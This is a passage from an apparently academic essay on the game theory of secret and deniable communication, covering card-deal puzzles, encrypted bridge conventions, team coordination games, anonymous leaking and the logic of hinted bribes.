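The five-hand announcement satisfies the puzzle's conditions, but the opponent still learns something. Before it, the sender was as likely as the ally to hold any given card. Afterwards, the 0 appears in two of the three remaining hands and the 5 in only one. If those hands are equally likely, the opponent may now think the sender is twice as likely to have the 0 as the 5, as *Who holds the best card?* (van Ditmarsch, Fernández Duque and colleagues, 2021) points out. This would help an opponent who has to bet on a card or choose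 which one to attack.

Swanson and Stinson define two standards that capture the difference. Under *weak security*, the opponent's probability that the sender holds a given card must stay strictly between 0 and 1. Under *perfect security*, the announcement must not change that probability, which is 1/2 here. The sender can meet the stricter standard by listing seven hands instead of five: 012, 034, 056, 135, 146, 236 and 245. An opponent holding the 6 can rule out the three hands that contain it, leaving 012, 034, 135 and 245. Each of the other six cards appears in exactly two of these four hands, so its probability is still 1/2.

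| Card | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any announcement | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After the five-hand announcement | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After the seven-hand announcement | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The numbers are the opponent's probabilities that the sender holds each card, if the remaining hands are equally likely. Whether they are equally likely depends on how the sender chooses between possible announcements. Swanson and Stinson assume that the opponent knows how the sender chooses, and show that the remaining hands are equally likely if every hand has the same number of announcements available and the sender picks each with equal probability.

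Even the seven-hand announcement protects only single cards. It cuts the sender's possible hands from 20 to 4, so an opponent who saw the sender play the 0 and the 3 would know that the last card was the 4. The olympiad's solution is shorter but reveals more. The sender announces the remainder when she divides the sum of her cards by 7, which here is 3. All seven cards add to 21, which leaves no remainder, so the ally can work out the opponent's card from the sender's remainder and his own cards. The opponent can narrow the sender's hand down to 012, 145 or 235, so the odds on individual cards are uneven again.

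### Winkler's bridge conventions

The research on card deals grew out of bridge. Two partnerships first compete in an auction, making bids that everyone hears. The bids settle the contract, which is how many tricks a side must win and which suit, if any, is trumps. Players also use bids to tell their partners about their cards. In effect, the rules enforce Kerckhoffs's principle by forbidding private agreements, so a partnership must tell its opponents what its bids mean.

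Partners can still learn more from a bid than their opponents do. In Winkler's example, a player holds three aces and their partner's reply shows one ace. Everyone learns that the partner has an ace, but only the player with the other three knows which one. Winkler argued that the laws do not oblige players to reveal what they deduce from their own cards, and used this to design bids that opponents could not interpret even after a full explanation.

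In the convention he calls the key-card raise, one player opens the bidding with a major suit, say spades. The partner replies three no-trumps, which promises support for spades and either the ace or the king of that suit. If the opener has the other card, both partners know who has which, but the opponents don't. The opener can use this as a key to say whether he has a *control* in diamonds, meaning a holding that stops the opponents from quickly winning tricks there. A bid of four diamonds shows a control if the opener has the king of spades and denies one if he has the ace.

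This is the one-time pad in another form, with the spade honour as the key, the diamond control as the secret and the bid as the public message. Winkler describes an opponent who leads the first card after such an auction and wants to attack the partnership's weak suit. The bidding is equally consistent with weakness in hearts or diamonds, so the opponent has to guess. Winkler admits that an opponent who guesses correctly loses nothing, and that encryption is "helpless against good guessers". The key also stops being secret once the opener plays the ace or king of spades.

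Players need the auction to find a good contract and have few bids to spare, so Winkler tries to create a key using only bids that are useful anyway. The promise of a top spade helps the partnership decide how high to bid even if the encryption fails. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues do something similar in a card puzzle where only the best card matters. The sender holds cards 0, 1 and 2, the ally holds 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the opponent holds 7. Lower numbers are more valuable. The ally asks whether the sender has one of 2 and 3, and she says yes. They can now use these less valuable cards as a key, and she can say, "If I have the 2, my best card is the 0. If I have the 3, it is not."

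A three-way key appears in Winkler's short story *My Night at the Cryppie Club*, about a bridge club full of codebreakers. The opener's partner has promised two of the top three spades, so both of them know which one the opener has. The opener's bid of four diamonds then asks about diamonds if he has the ace of spades, hearts if he has the king and clubs if he has the queen. The narrator has heard a complete explanation of the bid but still doesn't know which suit to attack.

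According to Fischer and colleagues, the bridge authorities turned down one of Winkler's conventions when it was proposed for tournaments in Britain. They also restricted encrypted signals, in which the defenders pass information through the cards they play after the auction. Bridge Club Live's *Permitted Leads, Signals and Discards* quotes a World Bridge Federation rule against signals whose message is hidden from the declarer, the player trying to make the contract, by a key that only the defenders have. The American Contract Bridge League (ACBL, 2012) did not approve encrypted signals either in its chart of permitted conventions. The rules on bidding seem to have been less clear. In the forum post *Encrypted bidding*, DinDIP (2010), a player reviewing a book of Winkler's, reports finding bans on encrypted signals but none on encrypted bids.

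The ban on encrypted signals had to go further than the duty of disclosure, because opponents may be unable to read a message even after a partnership has fulfilled that duty by explaining its method in full.

### What a shared secret is worth to a team

A shared secret can be valuable even if the partners have nothing to tell each other. Suppose two teammates each choose heads or tails, and at the same time an opponent tries to guess their choice. The team wins if the teammates match and the opponent guesses wrong.

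If the teammates choose independently, the most they can guarantee is a 1/4 chance of winning. They can do this by each tossing a fair coin. They then match half the time, and the opponent guesses wrong in half of those cases. To see why they can't do better, let *p* and *q* be their probabilities of choosing heads. The team wins with probability *pq* if the opponent guesses tails and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) if the opponent guesses heads. The product of these winning probabilities is *p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 1/16 because *p*(1 − *p*) and *q*(1 − *q*) are each at most 1/4. So at least one of the winning probabilities is 1/4 or less, and the opponent can make the corresponding guess.

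A public coin toss doesn't help the teammates. If they follow it, the opponent guesses the same side and the team always loses. Whatever the result, all three players know it, so the team is still playing the original game with a 1/4 chance of winning. But if the teammates share the result of a secret coin toss, they always match and the opponent guesses wrong half the time, which doubles their chance of winning to 1/2.

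von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the general concept behind the lower figure. A *team-maxmin equilibrium* gives teammates with identical interests the best payoff they can guarantee against an opponent when they must randomise independently. In a later version, *team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation*, the teammates can secretly agree on a joint random plan before play begins. Celli and Gatti (2018), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, compare both with a third situation, in which the teammates can also communicate during the game.

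One example adds a teammate who acts only as a spy. The opponent moves first, the spy sees the move and reports it to the other teammates, and they choose their moves accordingly.

| What the teammates have | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Independent coins, or a coin tossed in public | 1/4 |
| A secret shared coin | 1/2 |
| A spy's report of the opponent's choice | 1 |

In this particular game, the spy could even announce the report publicly. The opponent would already know what it said and would have no move left to make, while the teammates could still act on it.

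The value of a shared secret grows with the number of teammates and options. In Celli and Gatti's version of the game, every teammate must pick the option that the opponent has already secretly chosen. With two teammates and ten options, the team wins 1 time in 100 if they choose independently and 1 time in 10 if they share a secret random choice. With five teammates and two options, the team wins 1 time in 32 without the shared secret and 1 time in 2 with it. According to Celli and Gatti, *Team-Maxmin Equilibrium* (Basilico and colleagues, 2017) shows that when all players choose once and have the same number of options, no game produces a larger ratio between these two chances of winning than games like these.

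These are worst cases. In games that Celli and Gatti generated at random, teams lost extremely little by being unable to communicate during play. A team gains most from a secret when its members must coordinate exactly and the opponent would exploit any pattern.

Without a shared secret, it also matters which side must commit to its strategy first. The order makes no difference under the *minmax theorem*, which covers two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss and each side may randomise. *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021), a set of university course notes, uses a similar coin game to show that the theorem fails for teammates who can't coordinate. In the heads-or-tails game above, a team that must fix its probabilities first can guarantee only a 1/4 chance of winning. If the opponent must commit first, the teammates can both choose the side that the opponent is less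 likely to guess, and win at least half the time. With a secret shared coin, the team can guarantee a 1/2 chance whichever side commits first.

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which teammates can agree on a random plan beforehand but cannot talk during play. Bridge is one example, and poker with secretly cooperating players is another. Finding the team's best plan in these games is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists expect no method to solve every case quickly. Celli and Gatti showed that the problem becomes much easier if teammates can exchange all their private information as they play, so the difficulty comes from the information they can't share.

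Carminati and colleagues treat such a team as a single player who forgets information, because each teammate takes turns without knowing what the others have seen. They convert the game into an equivalent one for a player who forgets nothing, and compress it by storing repeated situations only once. In their experiments, this was much faster than earlier methods when teammates had little private information. For a game with *H* positions and at most *b* options per turn, their upper limit on the size of the resulting game is proportional to *H* × (*b* + 1)^(*k* + 1), where *k* measures how unequally the team's information is spread. With two options per turn, each increase of one in *k* triples the limit. They also show that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no method can entirely avoid this kind of growth.

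### When working out the code is costly

The opponents discussed so far have unlimited computing power. Most everyday encryption relies on real opponents having limited computing power, because it uses calculations that are easy in one direction and, as far as anyone can tell, very hard to reverse without a key. Vartiainen (2009), in *A Simple Model of Secure Public Communication*, asks whether public communication can be secure without assuming that any particular calculation is hard.

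Vartiainen's game resembles the one with heads and tails, but the players have endless options, and the opponent wins only by making the same choice as both teammates. If thinking takes no effort, public messages don't help the teammates. As in Fischer and colleagues' argument, the opponent can copy whatever a teammate would do after hearing the messages, so the teammates again get at most 1/4 of the prize.

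Now suppose that every player loses a small amount of payoff for each *contingency*, meaning each separate response that they prepare. The teammates lay out their options in a square grid. One publicly announces a random row, the other a random column, and both choose the option where the two cross. The teammate who picks the row knows it in advance and has to prepare only for the possible columns, while the opponent has to prepare for every combination.

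In a game with a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns, suppose whoever wins gets a prize of 1 and each contingency costs 0.0002 to prepare for. Each teammate prepares 100 responses, which costs 0.02. Preparing for all 10,000 combinations would cost the opponent 2, twice the prize. Preparing for a few isn't worthwhile either, because each one costs 0.0002 and adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning, worth 0.0001. The opponent therefore stays out, and each teammate keeps 0.98. Neither teammate gains by preparing fewer responses, since each one adds a 1 in 100 chance of meeting the other.

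Lower computing costs help the team, even when the opponent's costs fall too. If everyone's cost per contingency falls to 0.000002, the opponent could cover the old grid for 0.02. But the teammates can switch to a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, which again makes interception unprofitable and costs each of them only 0.002. As the cost approaches zero, the teammates' payoff approaches the full prize. If the cost is exactly zero, the opponent can cover a grid of any size, and the teammates' payoff drops back to 1/4 or less. Vartiainen concludes that players with unlimited computing power are a poor approximation even of players whose computing costs are close to zero.

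The result depends heavily on everyone paying the same for computing. If computing became 10,000 times cheaper for the opponent while the teammates still paid 0.0002, the teammates would need a grid of more than 7,000 rows and columns to keep the opponent out. That would cost each of them about 1.4, which is more than the prize. Standard encryption gives the sender and the ally a far bigger advantage than a grid does, but they must trust that the underlying calculations are hard. Vartiainen says most computer scientists believe this, though it may be impossible to prove.

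### Hiding who spoke

A sender with no key cannot hide the message from an opponent with unlimited computing power. The sender may still be able to hide something else, for example by holding a conversation that gives the opponent no grounds to object, or by leaving doubt about who revealed the secret. *Cryptogenography* (Brody, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2014), whose title means "hidden source writing", studies the second possibility. Its motivating cases are dissidents who want to publicise a planned crackdown and employees who leak documents. Both fear punishment more than they fear the opponent hearing the news.

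In the basic problem, one member of a group knows a secret bit, and each member is equally likely to be that person. The group talks in public and then agrees on an answer. The group succeeds if its answer is right and an eavesdropper who heard everything makes a wrong guess about who knew the secret. If a group of two said nothing and picked an answer at random, it would be right half the time and the eavesdropper would be wrong half the time, so the group would succeed with probability 1/4.

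Brody and colleagues' procedure for two people raises this to 1/3. The first person either speaks or lets the second person speak. She speaks with probability 1/3 if she knows the secret and 2/3 if she doesn't. Whoever speaks states the secret if they know it and a random bit if they don't, and both people take that bit as the answer.

The person who knows the secret therefore speaks a third of the time and is always right. The other person speaks two thirds of the time and is right in half of those cases, or a third of the total. So the answer is right two thirds of the time, and when it is, the speaker is equally likely to be either person. The eavesdropper can only guess which of them knew the secret, so the chance that the answer is right and the eavesdropper guesses wrong is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. If the person with the secret simply announced it, the answer would always be right, but the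 eavesdropper would always know who had leaked it.

Larger groups can hide the source in a vote. Everyone announces a bit at the same time. The person with the secret announces the true one, the others announce random ones, and the group takes the majority as its answer. This works best with 23 people, who succeed about 54 percent of the time. With more than 23, the one true vote has too little influence on the result. Brody and colleagues improve on this by having everyone vote and then removing people one by one until a large enough majority of the remaining votes agree.

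| Group | Saying nothing | Best procedure found | Proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/8 |
| Many people | Just under 1/2 | 0.5644 | 0.75 |

The gain over saying nothing is modest, partly because a large crowd already hides its members well. No group can succeed more than 75 percent of the time. Brody and colleagues show that a group can always add a final round in which the person with the secret corrects a wrong answer, without changing the probability of success. The group then fails only when the eavesdropper identifies the source, which must happen at least a quarter of the time, even in a crowd of a million.

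## Deniable conversations under full observation

An opponent can understand every word of a conversation and still have no good reason to object to the decision that follows. *Subversive Conversations* (Antic, Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2025) studies two people who want the same thing but each hold only part of the information they need. They take turns talking, so each is the sender when speaking and the ally when listening. The opponent (the "observer" in the paper) sees the whole conversation and the decision, and may object if the decision was probably against the opponent's interests.

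The two allies have no code and no private channel. The opponent knows what everyone meant but can't tell whether the facts justified the decision, whereas with a veiled offer the opponent is unsure what the speaker meant. A *subversive conversation* always leads the allies to the decision they would have made in private and never gives the opponent grounds to object. Farrell and Gibbons use "subversion" to mean almost the reverse, where the opponent's presence destroys communication.

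### The mining example

Two managers must decide whether to open a mine. Manager X knows only its economic benefit and manager Y only its environmental cost. Each figure is 0, 1/2 or 1, and all nine combinations are equally likely.

| | Benefit 0 | Benefit 1/2 | Benefit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 0 | Mediocre | Good | Good |
| Cost 1/2 | Bad | Mediocre | Good |
| Cost 1 | Bad | Bad | Mediocre |

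Both managers want to open good and mediocre mines but not bad ones. The public, the opponent here, cares more about the environment and wants only good mines, but it will tolerate an approval if the mine has at least an even chance of being good.

In private, X would simply tell Y the benefit and Y would decide. If they did this in public, the public would draw these conclusions whenever Y approved a mine:

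| Benefit X states | Costs at which Y approves | Public's probability that the mine is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0 or 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0, 1/2 or 1 | 2/3 |

The plan fails when X states a benefit of 0, because such a mine is mediocre at best. Letting Y go first doesn't help, since a mine with a cost of 1 is also mediocre at best. But when the benefit is 1, the public is more confident than it needs to be. The managers can use that extra confidence by hiding from the public, at first, whether the benefit is 0 or 1.

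X therefore begins by saying whether the benefit is medium. If it is, Y rejects the mine when the cost is 1 and otherwise approves it, saying only that the cost is not high. If it is not, X tells Y to decide. Y approves the mine if the cost is 0. If the cost is 1/2 or 1, Y asks what X thinks without saying which it is. X now knows the cost is not low, so she rejects the mine if the benefit is 0 and approves it if the benefit is 1.

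| What the public has heard | Possible (benefit, cost) | Decision | Probability that the mine is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium benefit, high cost | (1/2, 1) | Reject | 0 |
| Medium benefit, cost not high | (1/2, 0) or (1/2, 1/2) | Approve | 1/2 |
| Benefit not medium, low cost | (1, 0) or (0, 0) | Approve | 1/2 |
| Cost not low, low benefit | (0, 1/2) or (0, 1) | Reject | 0 |
| Cost not low, high benefit | (1, 1/2) or (1, 1) | Approve | 1/2 |

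The managers approve all six good and mediocre mines and reject all three bad ones, as they would in private. After each approval, the public is left with two possibilities, one good and one mediocre, so the public has no grounds to object. Neither manager has a reason to lie, because telling the truth already gets them the decision they want.

Y learns no more about the benefit than the public does, but she can infer more from the news because she already knows the cost. For example, after "medium benefit", Y knows exactly how good the mine is, while the public does not. When Y approves a mine because the cost is low, only X knows whether it is good or mediocre. Y doesn't need to know, since the managers want to open it in either case.

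### The deniability constraint

The general model divides the possible states into three zones. The allies and the opponent all want to accept the proposal in the *acceptance zone* and reject it in the *rejection zone*. In the *conflict zone*, only the allies want to accept it. In the example, these zones correspond to the good, bad and mediocre mines, respectively.

A rejection never causes trouble, because the allies reject only when the opponent would too. An acceptance tells the opponent that the state is in either the acceptance zone or the conflict zone. The *deniability constraint* requires that, for every conversation that ends in acceptance:

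P(acceptance zone, given the conversation) ≥ P(conflict zone, given the conversation)

Antic and colleagues compare the opponent's test for objecting with the "balance of probabilities" standard in American civil cases. An opponent who applied the criminal standard would be easier to satisfy, because they would object only when sure beyond reasonable doubt that the allies had acted against the opponent's interests.

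The constraint has to hold after each possible conversation, not just on average. When X states the benefit at once, half of the mines the managers approve are good, the same proportion as in the conversation that works. But the plan fails because the public can identify one case in which the approved mine is certainly mediocre.

### A conversation for biased committees

Suppose a committee must hire one of two candidates. X has assessed the first and Y the second, and each score is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The opponent, perhaps a dean, wants the better candidate. X and Y both favour the first, and may prefer to hire that candidate even if the second is better.

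Suppose they want the first candidate unless the second scores more than 0.5 higher. If X announces the first candidate's score of 0.3 at the start, Y will hire that candidate whenever the second scored 0.8 or less. The dean would then put the chance that the first is better at 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 37.5 percent, and object.

In the solution, X and Y start with vaguer statements. Each says "in" if her candidate's score is between 1/4 and 3/4 and "out" otherwise. If only one says "in", she then states her candidate's exact score and the other decides.

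Suppose the first candidate scores 0.3 and the second 0.78. X says "in", Y says "out", and X then states 0.3. Y's "out" has already ruled out every score from 0.25 to 0.75 for the second candidate, most of which would have put the committee in conflict with the dean. Y will hire the first candidate if the second scored below 0.25 or between 0.75 and 0.8. When Y hires the first, the dean therefore puts the chance that the first is better at 0.25 ÷ 0.30, or five in six, and has no reason to complain, even though the committee has hired the candidate who is worse by 0.48.

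Even a committee that always wanted the first candidate could use this conversation. After X says "in" and states her score, the second candidate's score is equally likely to be in the bottom quarter, where the first candidate is better, or in the top quarter, where the second is, so the chance that the first is better is one half. The same is true with the roles reversed if Y says "in" and X says "out".

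If both say "in" or both say "out", they start again. After two "in"s, both scores are between 1/4 and 3/4, and the committee faces the original problem on a smaller scale. The new "in" covers scores from 3/8 to 5/8. After two "out"s, both scores are in the top or bottom quarter. Closing the gap between these quarters doesn't change which candidate is ahead, so this is also the original problem on a smaller scale. The new "in" covers scores from 1/8 to 1/4 and from 3/4 to 7/8. Each attempt has a one in two chance of producing different answers, so fewer than one conversation in a thousand lasts beyond ten attempts.

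This works however biased the committee is, even if the dean doesn't know how biased that is. The person who decides always knows both scores, so she can apply whatever rule the committee prefers. The conflict zone is largest when the committee always favours the first candidate. A less biased committee has fewer cases in that zone, which makes the constraint easier to meet. The mining conversation is less adaptable because Y sometimes approves a mine without knowing its benefit.

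Antic and colleagues also give a version that always ends within four turns. X begins by naming two scores that add up to 1, such as 0.3 and 0.7, one of which is her own. If Y's score lies between them, she states it and X decides. Otherwise Y passes, X states her true score, and Y decides. No conversation that suits every degree of bias is guaranteed to end sooner. X cannot safely open with a score below 1/2, and Y cannot safely reply with a score close to 1, because the first candidate would then almost certainly be worse.

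The approach extends to an opponent who would reject the proposal if nobody said anything. Suppose *x* is now a benefit and *y* a cost. The allies want to accept whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, while the opponent wants to accept only if it exceeds the cost by some margin. A more complicated conversation works for any margin up to 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. At that limit, the opponent initially thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the proposal is worth accepting. The allies reject half of all proposals, so their acceptance doubles that chance to 50 percent.

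### Slack and dead-ends

The limit of 0.29 follows from the condition that *slack*, the probability of the acceptance zone minus the probability of the conflict zone, cannot be negative in a subversive conversation. If agreement is at least as likely as conflict after each acceptance, it must also be at least as likely overall. In the mining example, slack is zero because there are three good mines and three mediocre ones. If the public also disliked mines with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 1/2, the acceptance zone would contain two combinations and the conflict zone four. At least one approval would then be indefensible, whatever the managers said.

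Non-negative slack would also be sufficient for a single expert who knew both pieces of information, because the expert could say only "accept". But two allies have to work out in public whether they want to accept, so slack must stay non-negative at every stage of their conversation, which is sometimes impossible.

Suppose each ally has a signal that is good with probability 2/3 and bad otherwise. The allies want to accept if at least one signal is good, but the opponent wants them to accept only if both are.

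| | Y's signal good | Y's signal bad |
|---|---|---|
| X's signal good | 4/9, acceptance zone | 2/9, conflict zone |
| X's signal bad | 2/9, conflict zone | 1/9, rejection zone |

Slack is zero, so a single expert would succeed. Suppose X says something that changes the opponent's probability that her signal is good from 2/3 to *p*. The acceptance zone then has probability 2*p*/3 and the conflict zone (2 − *p*)/3, so slack is *p* − 2/3. A message that lowers the probability makes slack negative, so X cannot send one. She cannot send one that raises it either, because under Bayes' rule a message can raise the probability only if some other message would lower it. She can't even accept the proposal outright, since only an X with a good signal would do that, and not accepting would therefore lower the probability. Y is in the same position. However long they talk, neither can tell the other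 anything, which Antic and colleagues call a *dead-end*.

More slack would not help this pair. If each signal were good 90 percent of the time, the acceptance zone would have probability 0.81 and the conflict zone only 0.18, and X could safely accept whenever her own signal was good. But the allies want to reject when both signals are bad, so one of them must first learn that the other's signal is bad, and the opponent learns it too. If the ally who learns this has a good signal and accepts, the opponent knows that only one signal is good. The mining managers avoid this problem because Y never says whether a cost that is not low is 1/2 or 1, whereas here a signal that is not good must be bad.

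When each ally has a finite number of possible signals, every dead-end breaks down into copies of this game and two others, apart from relabelling. In the first, the allies want to accept when their signals match, while the opponent wants both signals to be good. One ally has to state her signal to find out whether they match, and an acceptance then reveals the other's. In the second, the allies need one good signal and the opponent cares only about X's signal. This game is a dead-end when slack is zero, but not if X's signal is good at least half the time, because Y can then state her signal and leave the decision to X.

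### Working backwards from safe endings

Finding such conversations by trial and error is difficult, so Antic and colleagues use a theorem that Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart published in 1986 about how the opponent's beliefs can move during a conversation. When the allies' information is independent, only X's statements change beliefs about *x* and only Y's change beliefs about *y*. A rational listener can't expect their beliefs to move in a particular direction, so possible increases in a probability must balance possible decreases. Beliefs that follow these rules eventually settle. A subversive conversation exists if the allies can make these beliefs settle, in finite time, at a point where the right decision is known and safe.

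The test works backwards from the end of the conversation. In the mining example, the conversation can safely end with a benefit of 0 and a cost that is not low (reject), or with a benefit of 1 and a cost that is not low (approve). These endings differ only in the benefit, so X can choose between them, and the situation just before she speaks is also safe. That situation differs only in the cost from another safe ending, in which the benefit is 0 or 1 and the cost is 0, so Y can choose between those two. One step earlier, X either announces a medium benefit, after which Y can finish alone, or rules one out, which leads to Y's choice. The managers started at this point, so the conversation works.

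In the game where the allies need one good signal and the opponent needs two, joining the safe endings in this way never produces a new starting point. The theorem shows that even conversations of unlimited length would not help. Incentives do not affect the calculation, because allies who always get their preferred decision have no reason to depart from the plan.

### What the result depends on

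Unlike allies who use a code, these allies need an opponent who agrees with them often enough. They hide each decision that the opponent would dislike among others that the opponent would welcome, so they cannot succeed against someone who opposes everything they want. The prisoners in Simmons's prisoners' problem could not use this method, because the warden would object to any escape.

The public may also only barely accept a decision. In the mining example, every approval leaves the public exactly undecided, and by assumption the public then lets the decision stand. If the public required a 60 percent chance that a mine was good, no conversation could satisfy it, because only half of the mines the managers want to open are good.

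The opponent must also have no control over the discussion. Listening live instead of reading the transcript later makes no difference, because slack is never negative and the opponent has no reason to stop the conversation partway through. Having the formal power to decide, while the allies only make recommendations, doesn't help the opponent either. But in the model, the opponent cannot interject, limit the number of turns or restrict what the allies may say, and any of these powers could matter a great deal. If the mining managers had to decide after one statement from X and one reply from Y, X would have to state the exact benefit, and a benefit of 0 would again give them away. An honest answer to one question about the cost could also expose a mediocre mine.

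In the model, X and Y choose a plan, and both must follow it. Other equilibria exist, including ones in which they communicate badly or not at all. Agreeing on a plan is easier than agreeing on a code, because the plan can be public. A company could print it in its rules of procedure without weakening it. The theorem shows only that a suitable conversation exists. A committee might fail to find it, or make a mistake while following it that can't be undone, such as X blurting out that the mine has no benefit.

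The independence of the allies' information, by contrast, makes their task harder. If their information were related, they might use it as a key to encrypt their messages. Antic and colleagues rule this out so that an ally can interpret the other's words no better than the opponent can, and the allies' only advantage is what each already knows.

### Transparency rules

Antic and colleagues conclude that making deliberations public may do little to make decision-makers accountable. Many institutions try to prevent biased hiring by requiring committees to document their reasons and by auditing their communications, and courts can subpoena the records. A committee that talks in the right order can comply with all of this and still hire whomever it would have hired in secret. In a 2022 version of the paper, Antic and colleagues say that eliminating the bias may require going "beyond transparency".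 Similarly, they say that putting workers on company boards may not restrain managers who control the flow of information and the course of the discussion.

Leaders often protect themselves by not asking questions. Antic and colleagues quote a White House Counsel who told President George W. Bush that, for his own protection, he didn't need to know the details of enhanced interrogation. Their organisations may make worse decisions because the leaders lack information. Carefully ordered questions would let a leader learn enough to decide while keeping the same protection.

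This conclusion can be welcome. Open-meeting laws might make experts speak less directly without stopping them from acting on the evidence. Activists under surveillance could also benefit, but only if the state watching them shares enough of their aims for the slack condition to hold.

The results assume that the allies control the procedure, which suggests that a regulator should try to control it instead. In the mining example, a rule requiring both managers to report their figures before any discussion would expose every mediocre mine. But the regulator would need some way to check the figures, because otherwise Y would have a reason to report a cost of 0 if the benefit and the cost were both 1/2.

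## Indirect speech and deniability

The committee members in Antic and colleagues' model know that they are on the same side. A driver who is thinking of bribing a police officer has only one listener, and has to choose the words before finding out which side the officer is on. A corrupt officer is an ally who will take the money and forget the speeding ticket, while an honest one is an opponent who will make an arrest.

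Lee and Pinker (2010), in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, argue that people hint to cope with this uncertainty. Their theory of the strategic speaker rests on a model they published with Martin Nowak in 2008. The driver might say that perhaps it would be best to take care of this here. A corrupt officer recognises the offer and takes the money. An honest officer may recognise it too, but would struggle to prove bribery in court, so the driver gets only the ticket.

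| The driver | Corrupt officer | Honest officer |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Ticket | Ticket |
| Offers a bribe openly | Goes free | Arrest |
| Hints at a bribe | Goes free | Ticket |

Hinting is not always the driver's best choice, because a corrupt officer may miss the hint and an honest one may still make an arrest.

### The price of a hint

Suppose a ticket costs the driver 100, a bribe costs 20, an arrest costs 1,000, and half of all officers are honest. Staying silent costs the driver 100. Openly offering a bribe costs 20 half the time and 1,000 the other half, or 510 on average. Now suppose 90 percent of corrupt officers accept a hinted bribe and 2 percent of honest officers punish the hint.

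| Officer | Response to the hint | Probability | Cost | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt | Takes the bribe | 0.45 | 20 | 9 |
| Corrupt | Writes the ticket | 0.05 | 100 | 5 |
| Honest | Makes an arrest | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Honest | Writes the ticket | 0.49 | 100 | 49 |

The hint costs 73 on average, less than either alternative. If honest officers punish it 20 percent of the time, the average cost rises to 154, and the driver should keep quiet.

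More generally, let *q* be the share of officers who are honest, *a* the chance that a corrupt officer takes up the hint, and *h* the chance that an honest one punishes it. The hint beats silence when

(1 − *q*) × *a* × (ticket − bribe) > *q* × *h* × (arrest − ticket)

The left side is what the driver can expect to save by reaching a corrupt officer, here 36. The right side is the expected extra cost of an arrest, which is 9 if honest officers punish 2 percent of hints and 90 if they punish 20 percent. The two sides are equal at 8 percent. The hint beats an open offer when

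*q* × (1 − *h*) × (arrest − ticket) > (1 − *q*) × (1 − *a*) × (ticket − bribe)

Here the driver compares the arrests that vagueness avoids with the bribes that fail because the officer missed the point. With half of officers honest, this is no contest, at 441 against 4. The best choice changes with the share of honest officers, if they punish 2 percent of hints:

| Honest officers | Silence | Open offer | Hint |
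|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 28 |
| 5 percent | 100 | 69 | 32.5 |
| 50 percent | 100 | 510 | 73 |
| 90 percent | 100 | 902 | 109 |

An open offer is best only when almost every officer is corrupt, and silence is best when more than 80 percent are honest.

All of this depends on *a* being much larger than *h*. Lee and Pinker show that if both kinds of officer act on a given remark equally often, a hint is never the best choice, because clearer wording would raise the chance of a successful bribe and the chance of an arrest by the same amount. With half of officers honest, each extra percentage point adds 4.10 to the driver's average cost, so the driver should say nothing. If the honest share were below (ticket − bribe) ÷ (arrest − bribe), which is 80 ÷ 980 or about 8 percent, each point would reduce the cost, so the driver should make the offer as clear as possible.

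Lee and Pinker therefore have to assume that an honest officer must be surer of a bribe before acting than a corrupt one. In their example, a corrupt officer takes the money when 80 percent sure that the driver is offering a bribe, while an honest one makes an arrest only when 99 percent sure. The driver should choose words that leave an officer between 80 and 99 percent sure. A driver who can't judge this in advance can apologize first, then praise the police, and only then ask about avoiding the paperwork, watching the officer's reaction at each step.

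People also hint at bribes when they risk embarrassment rather than arrest. A journalist whose magazine sent him to bribe head waiters dreaded their outrage and always asked indirectly, for instance whether there was any way to shorten his wait. Lee and Pinker explain the dread with the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people sort their relationships into a few distinct kinds. A head waiter has authority over the tables, and a bribe treats him as a trader. If he rejects that role, the result is embarrassment, which the diner weighs as the driver weighs arrest.

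Politeness alone would not explain such hints. Someone who needs a large favour from a superior can apologise at length and still ask openly, because the superior knows it is a favour and only has to decide whether to grant it. Hints can also be rude, as in "Didn't I already ask you to empty the dishwasher?"

### When everyone gets the hint

The model assumes the honest officer's reluctance, because it sets how often each kind of officer responds instead of deriving this from what the officer believes. But Lee and Pinker took the driver's remark from the film *Fargo*, which honest officers could have seen too. If only people offering bribes talked this way, every officer would understand the remark, just as every listener understands Sally's odd expression "swordfish" in Farrell and Rabin's example. It is hard to see why the remark would then protect anyone.

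A hint leaves room for doubt only if some innocent drivers say the same thing. Suppose 10 percent of drivers want to offer a bribe and use the phrase, and 1 percent of the others use it innocently. By Bayes' rule, an officer who hears it should be 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.009), or 92 percent, sure that it is an offer. The corrupt officer is sure enough to take the bribe, but the honest one is not sure enough to make an arrest. As the phrase becomes known as a way to offer bribes, however, innocent drivers have a reason to avoid it. If only one in a thousand of them still uses it, the probability rises above 99 percent and the honest officer makes an arrest, so the hint no longer protects the driver.

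Yet well-worn hints still seem to protect people. In *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, Peet (2024) illustrates the problem with a driver called Bassa, who tells an officer that he has plenty of cash and asks whether they could settle things now. When the officer mentions the law on bribery, Bassa says that he only wanted to pay the fine. Three claims about the case each look true but can't all be true together: Bassa has made it clear that he is offering a bribe, the officer is in no position to hold him responsible, and people can generally hold someone responsible for what that person has clearly done.

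### Proof and the cost of being wrong

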